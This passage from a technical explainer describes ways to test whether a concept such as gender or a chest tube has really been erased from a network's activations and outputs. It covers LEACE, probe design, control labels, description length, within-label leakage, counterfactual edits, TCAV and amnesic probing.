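3. Train a linear probe, then more flexible ones.
4. Compare each probe with chance, and with the same kind of probe trained on random or shuffled labels.
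5. Repeat the comparison within each task label.

Testing for the concept after LEACE requires new examples. LEACE makes the two groups' average activations equal on the sample used to fit it, so a linear probe must fail on that sample, and this failure doesn't show whether a probe would fail on other examples.

On new examples the averages differ slightly, because LEACE estimates them from a limited sample. He and colleagues work out roughly how much a linear probe could gain from this. They measure success by the *AUROC*, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose the layer has $d$ activations and the fitting sample has $n$ examples, a share $p$ of them with the concept. A linear score that made full use of the remaining difference would have an AUROC of about

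$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2np(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 768 activations and a balanced concept, this gives 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 with 100,000. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions and a concept that was easy to detect before erasure, and a trained probe will usually do worse. A linear probe slightly above chance on new data may therefore mean only that the eraser needed a larger sample.

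Related examples, such as photographs of the same person, should all go in either the training set or the test set. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or about 20 each. If one person's photographs are in both sets, a probe can predict gender by identifying the person and using the label it learned for them. He and colleagues therefore split CelebA by person and their radiographs by patient. In each of five rounds, they kept a fifth of the people for testing. They used 80% of the others to fit the eraser and 20% to train the probes, holding back a tenth of each part for choosing settings.

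The chance level depends on the measure. For accuracy, it is the share of the more common concept value, and the third section gave an example in which a rare concept leaked heavily while accuracy stayed below that level. For AUROC, it is 0.5 however rare the concept is. The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 balanced test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, so 52% is only weak evidence of leakage. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 points, and 52% is strong evidence.

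### From linear to flexible probes

The CelebA experiment shows how much the choice of probe and data can matter. He and colleagues took activations from four pretrained image encoders and formed 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute served as the task label and the other as the concept. They then applied LEACE and tried to predict the concept:

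| Probe | Data used for scoring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | the sample used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear | new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Each range spans the averages for the four encoders. The last row doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which covers only linear predictors. But anyone who relied on the first row alone would have concluded that the concept was gone.

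A flexible probe can also miss a concept that is there. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations with a single neural network, without the repeated refinement used in their full method. New neural-network probes then did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, which classifies an example by comparing it with stored training examples, still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. When Akbari and colleagues compressed the activations and retrained the neural probes, they did about as well as the support vector machine. The neural probes had failed at first because the uncompressed activations were hard to train on.

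For this reason, they test every eraser with ten probes and report the highest accuracy. The probes are a neural network with two hidden layers, trained from three random starting points, and a support vector machine with seven different settings. In a further check on the biographies, neither a deeper network nor random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) found more than these ten probes did. The highest of ten results can overstate leakage if the same examples are used to choose the probe and to score it, so the procedure above uses a separate set of examples to choose the probe.

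It also helps to train each probe on the activations from before removal. If it can't predict the concept from those activations, its failure after removal isn't evidence that the concept is gone.

### Control labels

When a flexible probe succeeds, however, it may have learned the task largely by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which every distinct word receives a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

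| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real labels but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units preserved its accuracy and raised its selectivity. The right amount of weight decay or a smaller training set also helped. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

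Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have used real structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the random-label control. Its new probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The control assigns random labels according to word identity, which the activations encode, so it partly measures the layer as well as the probe.

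In concept removal, leakage matters even when the probe has low selectivity. If a probe predicts gender for new people with 60% accuracy when guessing would give 50%, the activations depend on gender, however much capacity the probe needed. Control labels are more useful for finding errors in the test. For instance, one could give every person in CelebA a random label. If a probe can predict these labels for other photographs of the same people, it is recognising individuals, and it may be predicting gender the same way.

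Shuffling the concept labels also shows how high a probe can score by chance. He and colleagues shuffle the concept values among training examples with the same task label, retrain the probe and score it as usual. This preserves the association between concept and task label but destroys every other link between the concept and the activations. They repeat the shuffle many times and set the threshold at the AUROC that only 2.5% of the runs exceed, or at 0.52 if that is higher. The threshold was 0.523 for CelebA and 0.578 for the radiographs, which include far fewer examples of some combinations of concept and task label.

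The same idea works for other confounding variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the position. All 50 main probes beat controls whose labels were shuffled within each position, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

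### Description length

A probe's accuracy shows how well it predicts the concept after training, but not how hard the concept was to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once by counting the bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the activations. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits are needed.

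In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

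$$t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(c_j \mid h_j).$$

Suppose there are 1,600 examples of a balanced two-valued concept, and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Without compression, each label costs one bit. The table gives invented costs per label for the same layer before and after a partial removal:

| Labels | Bits per label before removal | Bits per label after removal |
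|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 310 bits | 700 bits |

The last probe is equally accurate in both cases, so comparing final accuracy would show no effect. The description length shows that removal made the concept harder to learn, but 700 bits is far below 1,600, so the layer still carries the concept.

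If a probe uses the activations to compress the concept labels, the expected reduction in code length per label, relative to a code based only on label frequencies, can't exceed the mutual information between activations and concept. A saving beyond sampling error is therefore evidence that the layer still carries the concept. A saving of zero doesn't prove that the activations are independent of the concept, because a better probe might compress the labels further.

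In 2020, Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random parts of speech with a large neural probe, and description length separated the two much more clearly than accuracy did:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels | Online code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
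| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels took 75% more bits to send. The number of bits also varied less than accuracy across ten probe designs.

Voita and Titov also tested a second code, the *variational code*, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits for the labels. The two codes agreed in their experiments. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work which found that variational codes often give loose estimates, while online codes follow the probe's performance on new data more closely. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used the online code to evaluate activations after adversarial removal. The online code is also easier to apply, since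 it needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs.

### Can a flexible probe fit its own training data?

An eraser might scramble the concept in a complicated but reversible way. A probe with too little data to learn the pattern could then fail on new examples even though the concept was still there. Akbari and colleagues therefore also check whether a flexible probe can fit its training examples. If activations with and without the concept overlap closely, a reasonably smooth boundary can't separate even the training examples. When they applied their eraser to BERT's activations for the biographies, the training accuracy of a probe with five hidden layers gradually fell to near chance.

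The result depends on how flexible the probe is. With enough dimensions, a probe can separate almost any set of examples. For instance, a linear probe on 768 activations can fit any labels for up to 769 examples, provided the activation vectors are affinely independent. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence of leakage by itself. A failure to fit doesn't prove removal either, because the probe's training may have gone wrong or the eraser may have mapped all the examples to a few points.

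Shuffled labels also help here, because if the activations are independent of the concept, the real labels are no easier to fit than shuffled ones. Suppose a probe reaches 70% training accuracy on the real labels. If it also reaches about 70% on most shuffled versions, that accuracy reflects only the probe's capacity. If it reaches 60% on nearly all of them, the activations depend on the concept. The comparison is valid only for examples that were not used to fit the eraser.

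### What the task label already reveals

The tests so far treat the data as a whole, which mixes two sources of information when the concept is associated with the task label. Someone who learns that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that the patient has a chest tube without looking at any activations. He and colleagues call this *imputation* and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information about the concept that the activations contain beyond what the task label provides.

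To measure imputation, they use the task label itself as the score for predicting the concept. As in the second section, let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares of positive task labels among examples with and without the concept, and let $b = q_1 - q_0$. Take one random image with a tube and one without. The label ranks them correctly if only the first shows a pneumothorax, and it gives a tie if both do or neither does. Its AUROC is therefore

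$$q_1(1-q_0) + \tfrac12\big[q_1 q_0 + (1-q_1)(1-q_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

If $b$ is negative, reversing the score gives the same result with the sign changed, so the label alone can achieve at most $0.5 + |b|/2$. For the 19,237 chest radiographs from the second section, $b$ is about 0.771 and this maximum is about 0.886.

If the activations contain nothing about the concept beyond the task label, no score computed from them can have an AUROC above the ceiling. Exceeding the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, apart from sampling error. Leakage is still possible when the AUROC is below the ceiling, because a probe may compare patients with the same diagnosis well but those with different diagnoses poorly.

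A direct test is to give the probe the task label as an extra input and compute the AUROC only from pairs of examples with the same label. Imputation can't help with such pairs, so an AUROC reliably above 0.5 is conditional leakage. He and colleagues average the results for the two labels, weighted by the number of pairs. They also advise reporting each label's result separately, since the average can hide a label for which the concept is easy to detect.

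### Why linear erasure leaves traces within labels

The second section explained why complete independence from an associated concept forces conditional leakage in any informative classifier with a two-valued label. He and colleagues show that linear guardedness has the same effect on averages. Let $s$ be the share of examples with $Y=1$, $\rho_y$ the share with the concept among those with label $y$, and $\mu_y$ their mean activations. Let $k_y$ be the covariance between activations and concept within label $y$. The overall covariance then has three parts:

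$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,C) = (1-s)\,k_0 + s\,k_1 + s(1-s)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The last part comes from the task label. It is large when the label is easy to read from the activations and closely associated with the concept. Linear erasure sets the left side to zero. If the mean activations still differ between the two labels, and the label is associated with the concept, the last part isn't zero and the within-label parts must cancel it. At least one of $k_0$ and $k_1$ is then nonzero, so a linear probe can detect the concept among examples with that label.

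For example, suppose the two labels are equally common and the concept matches the label in 80% of cases. After erasure, one activation still averages 1 unit higher for positive labels than for negative ones. The last term of the formula is $0.25 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.15$, so the within-label covariances must average $-0.15$. If the covariance is the same for both labels, this activation averages about 0.94 units lower for examples with the concept than for examples with the same label but without the concept. Erasure has made the overall covariance zero by making the covariance within each label negative, so the concept can still be detected among examples that share a label.

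Traces of the concept can also remain when the label and the concept are unassociated. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued concept. If the concept shifts the activations in one direction among positive examples and in another among negative ones, removing one direction can't eliminate both shifts.

### Faces and chest radiographs

In CelebA, the association between the attributes in a pair ranged from $|b| = 0$ to 0.684. He and colleagues chose the pairs before the main experiment and kept most of the data sealed until then. After LEACE, the AUROC within task labels averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four encoders, far above the threshold of 0.523. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, a linear probe reached only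 0.579 within labels, though this rose to 0.619 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

In the radiographs, the association is stronger and the concept matters more in practice, since a chest tube means that the patient had invasive treatment. The table gives AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs. "Best probe" means the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the last column is for a variant of LEACE described below.

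| Target and probe | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images, best probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scores exactly 0.5 on the sample used to fit the eraser, and the best probe scores 0.804 on new patients, below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the best probe scores 0.771, above the threshold of 0.578.

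Some of the linear leakage could come from fitting the eraser on too few patients. To measure this, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on a sample that included the released images, so that its guarantee held exactly for those images. A linear probe given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The task-conditional variant lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. Part of the leakage therefore comes from LEACE's objective and would persist with unlimited data.

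One proposed erasure method left more conditional leakage than no erasure. It computes the difference between the average activations with and without a tube, then subtracts this difference from the activations of patients with a tube. Because most of these patients also have a pneumothorax, much of the difference reflects the diagnosis. The method therefore shifts every image with a tube by a large fixed amount, and among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe can detect the tube from that shift. For BiomedCLIP, another medical encoder, the neural probe's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

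The medical evidence is limited to one pair of task label and concept, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues had also explored these radiographs before finalizing their plan, so the results are less independent than those for CelebA.

### Erasing within labels instead

Task-conditional LEACE makes the average activations with and without the concept equal within each task label, and leaves the differences that come from the label itself. It uses the LEACE formula from the third section with a different $P$. For a two-valued label, $P$ projects onto the span of the whitened $k_0$ and $k_1$, so the eraser removes up to two directions. Fitting the eraser requires examples labeled with both the task label and the concept value. The same transformation then applies to every image, so using it doesn't require knowing the diagnosis.

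On the radiographs, the variant left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE but preserved far more of the detector's performance. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax detector's AUROC by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for the variant. Most of the loss under LEACE came from pairs in which one image had both a tube and a pneumothorax and the other had neither, because the compensation described above lowers the scores of images with a tube. In a simplified model with normally distributed scores and equal separation in both groups, an AUROC of $\Phi(z)$ before erasure falls to $\Phi((1-b)z)$ for these pairs. With $b = 0.77$, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.62. He and colleagues suggest using a fuller version of this calculation to estimate the loss in AUROC before erasing anything. On the radiographs it somewhat overestimated the loss, because LEACE's guarantee held only partly for new patients.

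In exchange, the variant loses overall linear guardedness. The activations keep a covariance with the concept equal to $\rho_1 - \rho_0$ times their covariance with the task label, so the tube was easier to predict across all images (0.857, compared with 0.804 under LEACE). Testing only the whole population would wrongly suggest that the variant leaves more information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. The variant is unsuitable for equalizing output rates overall, however, because it is designed to preserve differences that come from the label.

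The variant doesn't stop nonlinear probes, which still scored 0.767 within diagnoses. It also needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis. Only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available to estimate a direction across 768 activations, and in that group a linear probe scored higher after the variant (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

On CelebA, the variant helped only where the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it avoided about two-thirds of the loss from comparisons between images with different concept values. In the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. The planned test of this benefit over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

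### Checking how concept and task overlap

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, offer a way to measure how much the task depends on what an eraser removes. They score a concept by how far a fitted probe reduces the loss below that of the best constant guess. They then erase one concept with LEACE and measure the change in another's score:

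$$\text{interference} = 1 - \frac{\text{score after erasure}}{\text{score before erasure}}.$$

If a probe for the task label reduces the loss by 0.40 before erasing gender and by 0.10 afterwards, the interference is 0.75. A high value suggests that removing the concept will reduce accuracy on the task. It doesn't show whether the concept and the label share features inside the network or are only correlated in the data, and a low value isn't evidence that the concept is gone.

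To check for gender within each profession, Akbari and colleagues plot the features that a nonlinear gender probe learns from the biographies after erasure. With earlier nonlinear erasers, men and women in the same profession still form distinguishable groups. With their own method, these groups overlap while the professions remain separate. But gender and profession are associated, so either the professions must overlap somewhat or some trace of gender must remain, within professions or across the whole dataset. The plot is too coarse to show which, but scoring a probe separately for each profession could measure how much gender information remains within it.

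## How can one test whether the outputs still depend on the concept?

The most direct test is to change only the concept in each input and see whether the outputs change more often than they do after an equally large edit that leaves the concept alone. If such edits aren't possible, one can compare the outputs for examples with and without the concept, or edit the activations, but the results are harder to interpret. A probe on the penultimate layer can't replace these tests, because the output layer may not use a concept that the probe easily detects, or may use one that the probe misses.

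### Why a probe doesn't settle it

If a linear output layer takes 768 activations and has two classes, only movement along the difference between the two weight vectors can affect the answer, so changes in the 767 perpendicular directions have no effect. If gender shifts the activations only along one of these 767 directions, a probe can predict gender perfectly even though gender doesn't affect the output.

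*Use and usability* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes treat a simple decoder as a proxy for what the next layer can use. This works well at the penultimate layer, because the next layer is also linear, but it shows only what an output layer could use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that equally accurate probes can pick out different directions, so a probe's success doesn't identify which direction the model uses, if any.

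Classifiers built on the same activations can rely on different features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes two small networks trained on the same frozen image encoder to recognise chainsaws, one by the wood in the picture and the other by the saw. Masking the wood lowered the first network's chainsaw score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. The second network showed the opposite. Any probe on the encoder would give the same result for both. The old and refitted output layers in the Bias in Bios experiment also shared activations but had very different gender gaps, so no measure of bias in those activations could have predicted both.

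Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the output. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then replaced activations from one image with those from another and recorded whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, linear probes decoded the count from the shapes' patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet replacing a single shape's patch could change the predicted count from 1 to 2.

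The first result follows partly from the architecture, since only the class token reaches a standard vision transformer's output layer. The probes in the middle layers may also have been weak because they had too little data, as the dataset had 750 training images, fewer than the 768 activations per patch. Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs in one network, and the property they studied was the task label itself.

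*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that one direction in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, affected the model's behaviour far more than any of 100 random directions of the same length. Using that direction to predict which of two tasks the model was doing gave only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so a search for the most predictive direction would have missed it.

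In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) identified the visual patterns behind a shortcut in an image classifier trained on biased data. The same patterns were distinguishable in a network trained without the bias, which had no reason to learn the shortcut. Weakening these patterns changed what the predictions relied on, which is evidence of use that a probe alone could not provide.

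Suitably designed measurements of activations can still track behaviour. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot-control models in scenes where the instruction calls for one task but a visual cue belongs to another. It measures whether the last layer's activations are closer to those typical of the instructed task or to those typical of the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setup, this measure correlated strongly with reliance on the cue. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the measure compares the cue with the instruction when the two conflict.

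### Tests that need only outputs and labels

The simplest way to test the outputs is to train a second classifier to predict the concept from the class scores. This requires new examples with known concept values but no access to the activations. If the second classifier beats chance by more than sampling error can explain, the data-processing inequality shows that the penultimate layer contains information about the concept, even if every probe on that layer failed to find it.

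One can also predict the concept from the classifier's answers alone, by guessing the concept value that most often accompanies each answer. This test misses differences in confidence. Suppose a classifier answers "nurse" equally often for men and women, but with a probability of 0.95 for women and 0.7 for men. Whenever the answer is "nurse", gender can be predicted from the probability but not from the answer itself. If someone later requires a probability of at least 0.8, the classifier will no longer label men as nurses.

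Neither version shows why the outputs predict the concept. The outputs of an accurate pneumothorax detector partly predict chest tubes even if the detector doesn't use them, because pneumothorax and chest tubes often occur together. The comparison should therefore also be made among examples with the same task label. A classifier's outputs can also depend on the concept without predicting it, as the XOR example showed.

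*Gaps in output rates*, overall or within task labels, can be computed from counts alone. Comparing rates within labels requires enough examples of every combination of concept and task label, which can be hard to find. Each test set of radiographs in the previous section had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of such images, the 95% interval around that rate extends about 10 percentage points either way, so only a large gap would be detectable. Changes that cancel out may also leave the rates equal, and a gap within a label may reflect differences in how easy the cases are.

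Measuring *worst-group accuracy* requires test data in which the usual correlation no longer holds, such as digits without stripes. Ordinary test data aren't enough because a classifier can be highly accurate on data that match its training set while relying on low-level cues that fail when they disappear or conflict with the object (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*).

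Worst-group accuracy misses influence that doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In Wang and Lu's comparison, two corrections rank differently on worst-group accuracy than on cue residual, where a lower residual means less remaining influence.

| Dataset | Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Last layer retrained | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | Cue removed from the input | 85.7% | 0.36 |
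| UrbanCars | Last layer retrained | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| UrbanCars | Cue removed from the input | 63.8% | 0.41 |

Choosing by worst-group accuracy would favor the correction that leaves more of the cue's influence. Removing the cue from the input also lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on Waterbirds images whose background matched the bird. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore come from damaged images as well as from dependence on the concept.

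One can also test the object and the shortcut separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares accuracy on object-only and shortcut-only images. With background and colour shortcuts, ResNet-18 relied mostly on the object when the training correlation was weak and increasingly on the shortcut when it was strong. High accuracy on shortcut-only images shows that the network can classify from the shortcut alone, but it may rely on the shortcut less when the object is visible. Images without an object are also unlike the training data, so the network may respond to them unusually.

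### Editing the concept in the input

Counterfactual pairs test dependence directly and reveal effects that cancel out in the overall rates, especially if one records changes in scores as well as in answers. However, it is hard to make an edit that changes only the concept. Removing a background can leave odd edges around a bird, which a classifier may react to.

A control edit measures this reaction. The chainsaw experiment compared each mask with masks of equal area placed elsewhere in the image. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) matches its controls more closely. One of its tests pastes the name of an absent object onto an image, and the control pastes the name of the object shown. Both edits add a word, but only the first is misleading, so the difference in error measures reliance on the text. On two of the models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the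 object did.

The conclusion also depends on how the inputs are edited. Geirhos and colleagues showed image networks pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, and the networks' answers suggested a bias towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suppresses one cue at a time and concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Putting two cues in conflict shows which one a network follows, while suppressing a cue shows how much worse the network performs without it. A test of concept removal should therefore use edits that resemble the changes expected in practice.

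### An invented example with 1,000 pairs

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 counterfactual pairs, changing the concept changes 300 predictions before removal and 60 after. An equally large edit that leaves the concept alone changes 50 predictions after removal.

Removing the concept reduced the number of changes from 300 to 60, a fall of 24 percentage points. Sampling error is at most about 3.4 points either way, so removal clearly made the classifier less sensitive to the edit. But most of the remaining 60 changes may have nothing to do with the concept, since the control edit causes only 10 fewer, a difference of 1 percentage point.

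How certain this excess is depends on which images change. Let $a$ be the number of images whose prediction changes only under the concept edit, $b$ the number whose prediction changes only under the control edit, and $n$ the number of pairs. An approximate 95% interval for the excess is

$$\frac{a-b}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

The same totals of 60 and 50 are compatible with very different intervals:

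| Changed by both edits | Only by the concept edit | Only by the control edit | Excess, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | −1.1 to 3.1 points |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | −0.1 to 2.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 to 1.6 points |

In the first two cases, the excess could be zero. In the last, the classifier almost certainly still reacts differently to the concept edit than to the control, though only on a few images. The researcher should therefore apply both edits to the same images and report the overlap. With separate sets of images, detecting a 1-point excess with 80% probability would take about 8,000 images per edit.

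Whether removal succeeded also depends on how much influence is acceptable. All three cases pass if the limit is an excess of 5 points, but none passes if it is half a point. Calculating the percentage of influence removed also requires the number of predictions that the control edit changed before removal. If that number was also 50, the excess fell from 250 to 10, a reduction of 96%. Without it, we know only that raw changes fell by 80%.

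The concept can also have a systematic effect that the totals don't show. Suppose 48 of the 60 changes are towards the class that usually accompanies the new concept value, compared with 25 of the 50 under the control edit. The two totals are almost equal, but such a large difference in the proportions would be unlikely if the concept had no influence.

### TCAV and the sign of an effect

*Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, needs no counterfactual pairs. Kim and colleagues calculate how sensitive the score of class $k$ is to the concept activation vector $v$:

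$$S_k(x) = \nabla_h s_k(h(x))^\top v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. A significance test then checks whether that share could be due to chance. Klochkov and colleagues recount that the method linked the class "apron" to gender and the recognition of ping-pong balls to race.

TCAV counts signs, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.01 for 90% of a class's images and −5 for the rest. The TCAV score is 0.9, which suggests that the concept supports the class, although the average sensitivity is about −0.49. The heart-recording experiment in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* is a real example, because the correction reduced the size of the artefact's effect but hardly changed its sign.

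TCAV is even less informative at the penultimate layer because $S_k(x) = w_k^\top v$ for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 (unless the product is exactly zero). A product of 0.001 gives the same score as a product of 10. After successful linear erasure, the probe also has no real concept direction to find, so the sign may depend on noise in the concept dataset. The size of $w_k^\top v$ relative to its size for other directions would be more useful but would still miss nonlinear traces.

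Results from earlier layers vary more and may not be stable. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*, a case study of heart-rhythm classification, finds that a statistically significant TCAV result may not hold when the network is retrained from a different random start. A cautious test would therefore cover several trained networks.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT:

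1. Train a linear probe to check that the property is readable.
2. Remove the property with INLP.
3. Pass the modified activations to the existing output layer and measure the change in its predictions.
4. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.
5. Supply the property's correct labels as extra inputs, retrain the final layer, and check whether performance recovers.

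Removing random directions controls for the damage that any deletion causes. Restoring the labels tests whether the loss came from the property itself or from other information that INLP removed with it. The table gives results for activations from BERT's last layer. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so accuracy before removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
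|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were readable, but removing them didn't reduce accuracy, so by this test the output layer didn't depend on them. This result applies only to these inputs, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

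For grammatical relations, the drop in accuracy to 7.1% is much weaker evidence than it appears. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for predicting words. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties, so even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of readability here, because always guessing the most common value gives 86.1% for named entities but 11.4% for grammatical relations. If we subtract each property's baseline and rank the properties again, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy is about 0.77.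 The phrase-boundary result still shows that a readable property can be unnecessary, but the experiment doesn't show that readability and use are unrelated.

### How reliable is removing or swapping a concept?

A later study found that the choice of eraser can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. The figures are word accuracies, again starting from about 94%:

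| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two cases provide no evidence that BERT used the property. LEACE, which removed far fewer directions, did more damage than its control every time, and Mean Projection also did more damage than its control every time. Restoring the labels after LEACE brought accuracy back to about 97%.

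The random control is weaker than it looks. A random direction in 768 dimensions contains, on average, 1/768 of the variation in the activations, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may contain much more. Deleting any directions with a lot of variation might therefore do more damage than deleting random ones. A stricter control would delete directions that have a similar amount of variation but are unrelated to the concept.

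Accuracy is also the wrong measure of change for a classifier with a spurious correlation, because removing a shortcut can change many individual answers while leaving accuracy the same or improving it. The test should therefore compare the scores and answers before and after the intervention. Even then, a change doesn't prove that the concept caused it, because Kumar and colleagues showed that an eraser may also remove task features associated with the concept.

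Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both incomplete removal and collateral damage. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how well it preserves another property. Both range from 0 to 1, and *reliability* is their harmonic mean. Separate probes, trained on the original activations, provide the measurements. For removing a two-valued concept, completeness is

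$$1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to one of the values after the intervention.

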